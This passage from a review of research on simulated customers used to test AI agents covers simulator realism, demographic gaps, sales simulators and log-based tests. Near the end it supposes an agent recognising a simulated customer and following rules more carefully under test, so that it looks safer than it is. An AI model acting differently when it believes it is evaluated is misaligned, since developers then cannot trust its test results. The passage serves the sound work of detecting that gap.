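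The researchers also blame that weakness for the agent succeeding less often with these four simulators than with people. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes work in which AI assistants did much worse with user models trained on real conversations, and takes this as a sign that cooperative simulators hide the assistants' weaknesses. But an assistant will also fail if the simulated user loses track of its goal. Without results from real people on the same tasks, a developer can't tell whether a simulated user is realistically difficult or broken.

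Training on real support chats has produced more realistic simulated customers. In *Evaluating Customer Simulators*, Veyret, Brabant and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned small language models on 87,677 technical-support chats between customers and staff of a telecommunications company. They gave each model descriptions of a customer and a support worker and had it write both sides of the conversation. Sixteen volunteers cast 333 votes comparing pairs of conversations without knowing which were real.

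Veyret and colleagues turned these votes into Elo ratings, which are also used to rank chess players. Real chats scored 1111 for realism, and the best simulator, with only half a billion parameters, scored 1103. On the usual Elo scale, a real chat would win about 51% of direct comparisons with one from that simulator. GPT-4o-mini, which is much older than today's best models, scored 845 when given only a prompt.

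A neural network trained to spot simulated conversations did better than the volunteers. It told the best simulator's conversations from real ones 97.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The volunteers may have missed patterns that show up only across thousands of chats, or the network may have relied on details that don't matter to a support agent.

The simulated customers did well on realism, but Veyret and colleagues did not measure whether an agent would succeed as often with them as with real customers. The recorded customers were also answering human staff, so the chats can't show how the same people would have responded to an AI agent that asks different questions.

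### Which customers the simulator resembles

*Lost in Simulation* used the shop tasks from τ-bench to study how results vary with the simulator and with the people it simulates. The agent, always GPT-4o, succeeded in 67.0% of the tasks when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Claude Sonnet 4.5 did. A developer who updated the simulator between two tests could mistake this 8.9-point difference for an improvement in the agent.

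The researchers then chose 18 tasks for people to try. They had run every task five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer, and they chose three tasks at each level from zero successes to five. With participants in the United States, the agent's success rate differed from the simulated rate by 15.1 percentage points on average. The agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded in simulation, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%.

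Part of the error on the hardest tasks could be due to chance. An agent with a true success rate of 20% will fail five times in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ = 0.33), so some tasks in the "never succeeded" group were probably easier than they looked. Rerunning the simulation on the chosen tasks would show how much of the gap remains.

The simulator also represented some groups of people better than others:

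| Participants in the United States | Agent's success rate | Average difference from simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Speakers of Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
| Speakers of African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |

Among participants aged 55 or over, the agent succeeded in 52.1% of the first group's attempts and 33.4% of the second group's, although the second group had only 22 people of that age. Among adults aged 18 to 34, the simulator fitted participants in India and speakers of African American Vernacular English equally badly, with a difference of 18.9 points for both. A single simulated success rate therefore may not show which customers the agent serves worst.

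Failures had different causes too. The researchers read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with people. They blamed the agent alone for 48.9% of the failures with simulated customers and 24.5% of those with people. People more often misunderstood something or left out part of the request. A developer who studied only simulated failures would spend too little time on helping confused customers.

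### Customers who decide not to buy

The participants in both studies were playing assigned roles, and someone who has agreed to return a water bottle for a researcher won't give up because it isn't worth the trouble. *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compared simulators with people who had a real decision to make. It used 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of which ended in a payment.

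Chen gave a language model the beginning of a real conversation and asked it to write the customer's next message. Another model rated this message and the real one from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy). The simulated messages scored 0.09 points higher than the real ones for customers who went on to buy and 0.40 points higher for those who didn't. Right after a sales pitch, simulated customers considered the offer 75% of the time, compared with 45% for real ones. An agent trained on such simulated customers might learn to pitch harder than real people will tolerate.

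Even a perfect simulator would show the difference between buyers and non-buyers that Chen treats as the main fault. Suppose that half of the customers who reach some point in a conversation will buy, and that their next message averages 3 on the scale, while the others' averages 1. The simulator can't distinguish the two groups in advance, so its best possible average is 2. Its simulated customers will then seem one point too keen compared with non-buyers and one point too reluctant compared with buyers. The stronger evidence of a fault is that the simulated customers were too keen in both groups.

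Chen tried to repair the simulator by telling it that it could be uninterested or impatient. This cut the average error to a fifth, but left the difference between the groups almost unchanged and made the simulated buyers too reluctant. Chen concludes that the instruction only moved the error from one group to the other. But by the reasoning above, an unbiased simulator would produce the same pattern, so the instruction may have helped more than Chen thinks.

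### Tests built from past conversations

A developer who has a log of real conversations can test an agent on those instead of inventing customers. The simplest method is to give the agent a real conversation up to some point and judge its next reply, which is Chen's method with the roles reversed. Everything the customer says is then real, but the test can cover only one reply at a time, because the log does not contain the customer's answer to a question the original agent never asked.

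In *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026) combine recorded sessions with a simulator. They collected 351 sessions in which people worked with AI agents on web apps, games and other projects. For each session, a program writes a profile of the person's goal, requirements, manner and reasons for stopping. The test starts with the person's real opening message and files, then a language model given the profile takes the person's role and continues the conversation with the new agent. *VISTA* (2026) also takes some of its simulated customers' profiles and goals from real conversations.

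A profile can include a person's reactions to the recorded agent as well as their needs. Somebody who complained throughout a session may have been responding to a bad agent, but if the program records them as a person who always complains, the simulated user will criticise a good agent too. Similarly, when one trader splits a purchase into several orders, a market model fitted to anonymous orders can treat the later ones as other people's reactions to the first.

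Zhou and colleagues tested whether existing methods of scoring simulators would detect this fault and nine others, which they had planted. Some of the faulty simulated users approved broken work, changed their goal or favoured one agent. The behavioural part of the fidelity score from *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* detected none of the ten faults, and three other methods detected five or six each. The behavioural part compares the average habits of whole groups of users, so it can miss a user who pursues the wrong goal. A simulator with a higher score could therefore still be useless for deciding which of two agents does better work.

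Zhou and colleagues' method caught all ten faults, though they had also designed the faults. Errors that cancel out could still distort part of its realism score. The simulator in these tests ran on GPT-5.6 Terra, which is newer than any of the 31 models above, and it still sent more messages per session than real users did. Making it stop too early brought its session length closer to the real figure, which raised that part of the score. Only a check of whether each person's requirements had been preserved revealed the problem.

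*Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) puts simulated users in the same situations as real ones and compares the two groups as a whole, because each simulated conversation can seem plausible even when the group is unrepresentative. It finds that simulated users do not reproduce some behaviour specific to a field.

An agent may also recognise that its customer is simulated. In Veyret and colleagues' experiment, a small neural network identified every conversation that involved GPT-4o-mini, and a capable agent could notice the same polite, complete sentences. If it then followed the rules more carefully than it does with real customers, the test would make it look safer than it is. Using real opening messages removes some of the clues, but a language model still writes the customer's later messages. A developer could check for this problem by asking the agent to sort real conversations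 from simulated ones, and by comparing how closely it follows the rules in each.

The researchers who recruited the 451 participants still recommend simulators for comparing many agents quickly. They suggest that people then repeat a smaller set of tasks, covering every kind of service and both easy and hard cases, and that developers report whether the agents rank in the same order with people as with simulators.
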